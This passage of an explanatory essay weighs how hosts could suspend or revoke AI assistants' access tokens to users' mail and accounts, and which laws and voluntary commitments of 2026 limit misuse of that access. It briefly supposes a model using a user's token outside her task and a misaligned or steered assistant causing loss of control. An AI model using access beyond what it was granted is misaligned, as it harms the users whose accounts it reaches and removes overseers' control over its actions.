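On 11 December 2024 a faulty internal change disrupted all of OpenAI's services, and the incident lasted more than four hours. ChatGPT recovered fully after three and three-quarter hours, and its users could presumably carry on as before. After a mass revocation of account access, however, each user would have to go through the consent screens again. If 100 million people had three connected accounts each and needed a minute to reconnect each account, they would spend 5 million hours in total.

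Some users would lose much more than a few minutes. A blind user might depend on the assistant to handle his mail, and Ruth might miss payments because nothing checked her invoices overnight. Criminals would probably send fake "reconnect your account" messages, which would look believable because users would be expecting a real one that day.

A temporary suspension would do less harm than revocation. Google could refuse OpenAI's tokens for a day without cancelling them, then accept them again if an investigation found nothing wrong. Suppose a day's suspension costs users 10 cents each on average, or $10 million for 100 million people, and the misuse it could prevent would do $1 billion of damage. Suspension would be worthwhile if the chance of such misuse were above 1%. If revocation cost $5 each, the chance would have to be above 50%. These costs are invented, but they illustrate why a host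 should be willing to suspend access on much weaker evidence than it would need to revoke it. If someone has copied the tokens, though, the host must cancel them, because they would start working again when the suspension ended.

A host could also block only sending and deleting, or cut off users in groups, starting with those at greatest risk. When nobody yet knows which tokens a thief has, it is reasonable to accept cutting off some people whose tokens turn out to be safe, as Facebook did in 2018.

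### What law and voluntary commitments require

None of the main laws and commitments in place at the end of 2026 limits how many people's accounts one company may have access to, but several would prohibit particular kinds of misuse or make them easier to detect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest to requiring audits, but it is voluntary. It calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

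*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies later accepted. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

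The controls in Mascellino's account concern what models can do, including helping with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Under them, companies should also ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. A model that used Ruth's token outside her task would seem to violate this, but a chief executive who had employees search users' mail would not, because no model would have done anything unintended. An auditor could still examine the token store, but the company hires the auditor and presumably agrees on what the audit will cover.

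Under the European Union's binding AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Act also obliges leading AI developers to adopt a safety policy (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's published framework for meeting European and Californian rules covers risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, which could include a steered assistant, and loss of control, which could include a misaligned one. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, but that provision doesn't mention users' access tokens.

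CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed bills requiring AI developers to adopt plans for reducing risk, and that the Illinois bill also requires a yearly outside audit and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety failures. California's law defines a catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and someone could secretly read a whole parliament's mail without causing any of these.

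European data-protection law is more useful against secret reading. It requires companies to use personal data only for stated purposes, keep it secure, report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. OpenAI would break this law if it searched European users' mail for political secrets, whoever gave the order. But the regulator would have to find out first, and might not fine the company until years later, as happened with Facebook. The law is also weaker against states because it doesn't cover national security activities.

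Open-banking rules come closest to limiting standing access. In the EU, a company that collects data from people's bank accounts must register with a financial regulator and may use the data only for the service the customer requested. To keep the access active, the customer must prove her identity again at least every 180 days. An American rule from October 2024 would have required new authorisation every year, but in 2025 a federal court blocked its enforcement while the regulator reconsidered it.

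No similar expiry date applies to mailboxes in general. If one did, Ruth's forgotten permission from April would end by October, even if ChatGPT had checked her mail every day. But OpenAI could still have access to the mailboxes of everyone who renewed.
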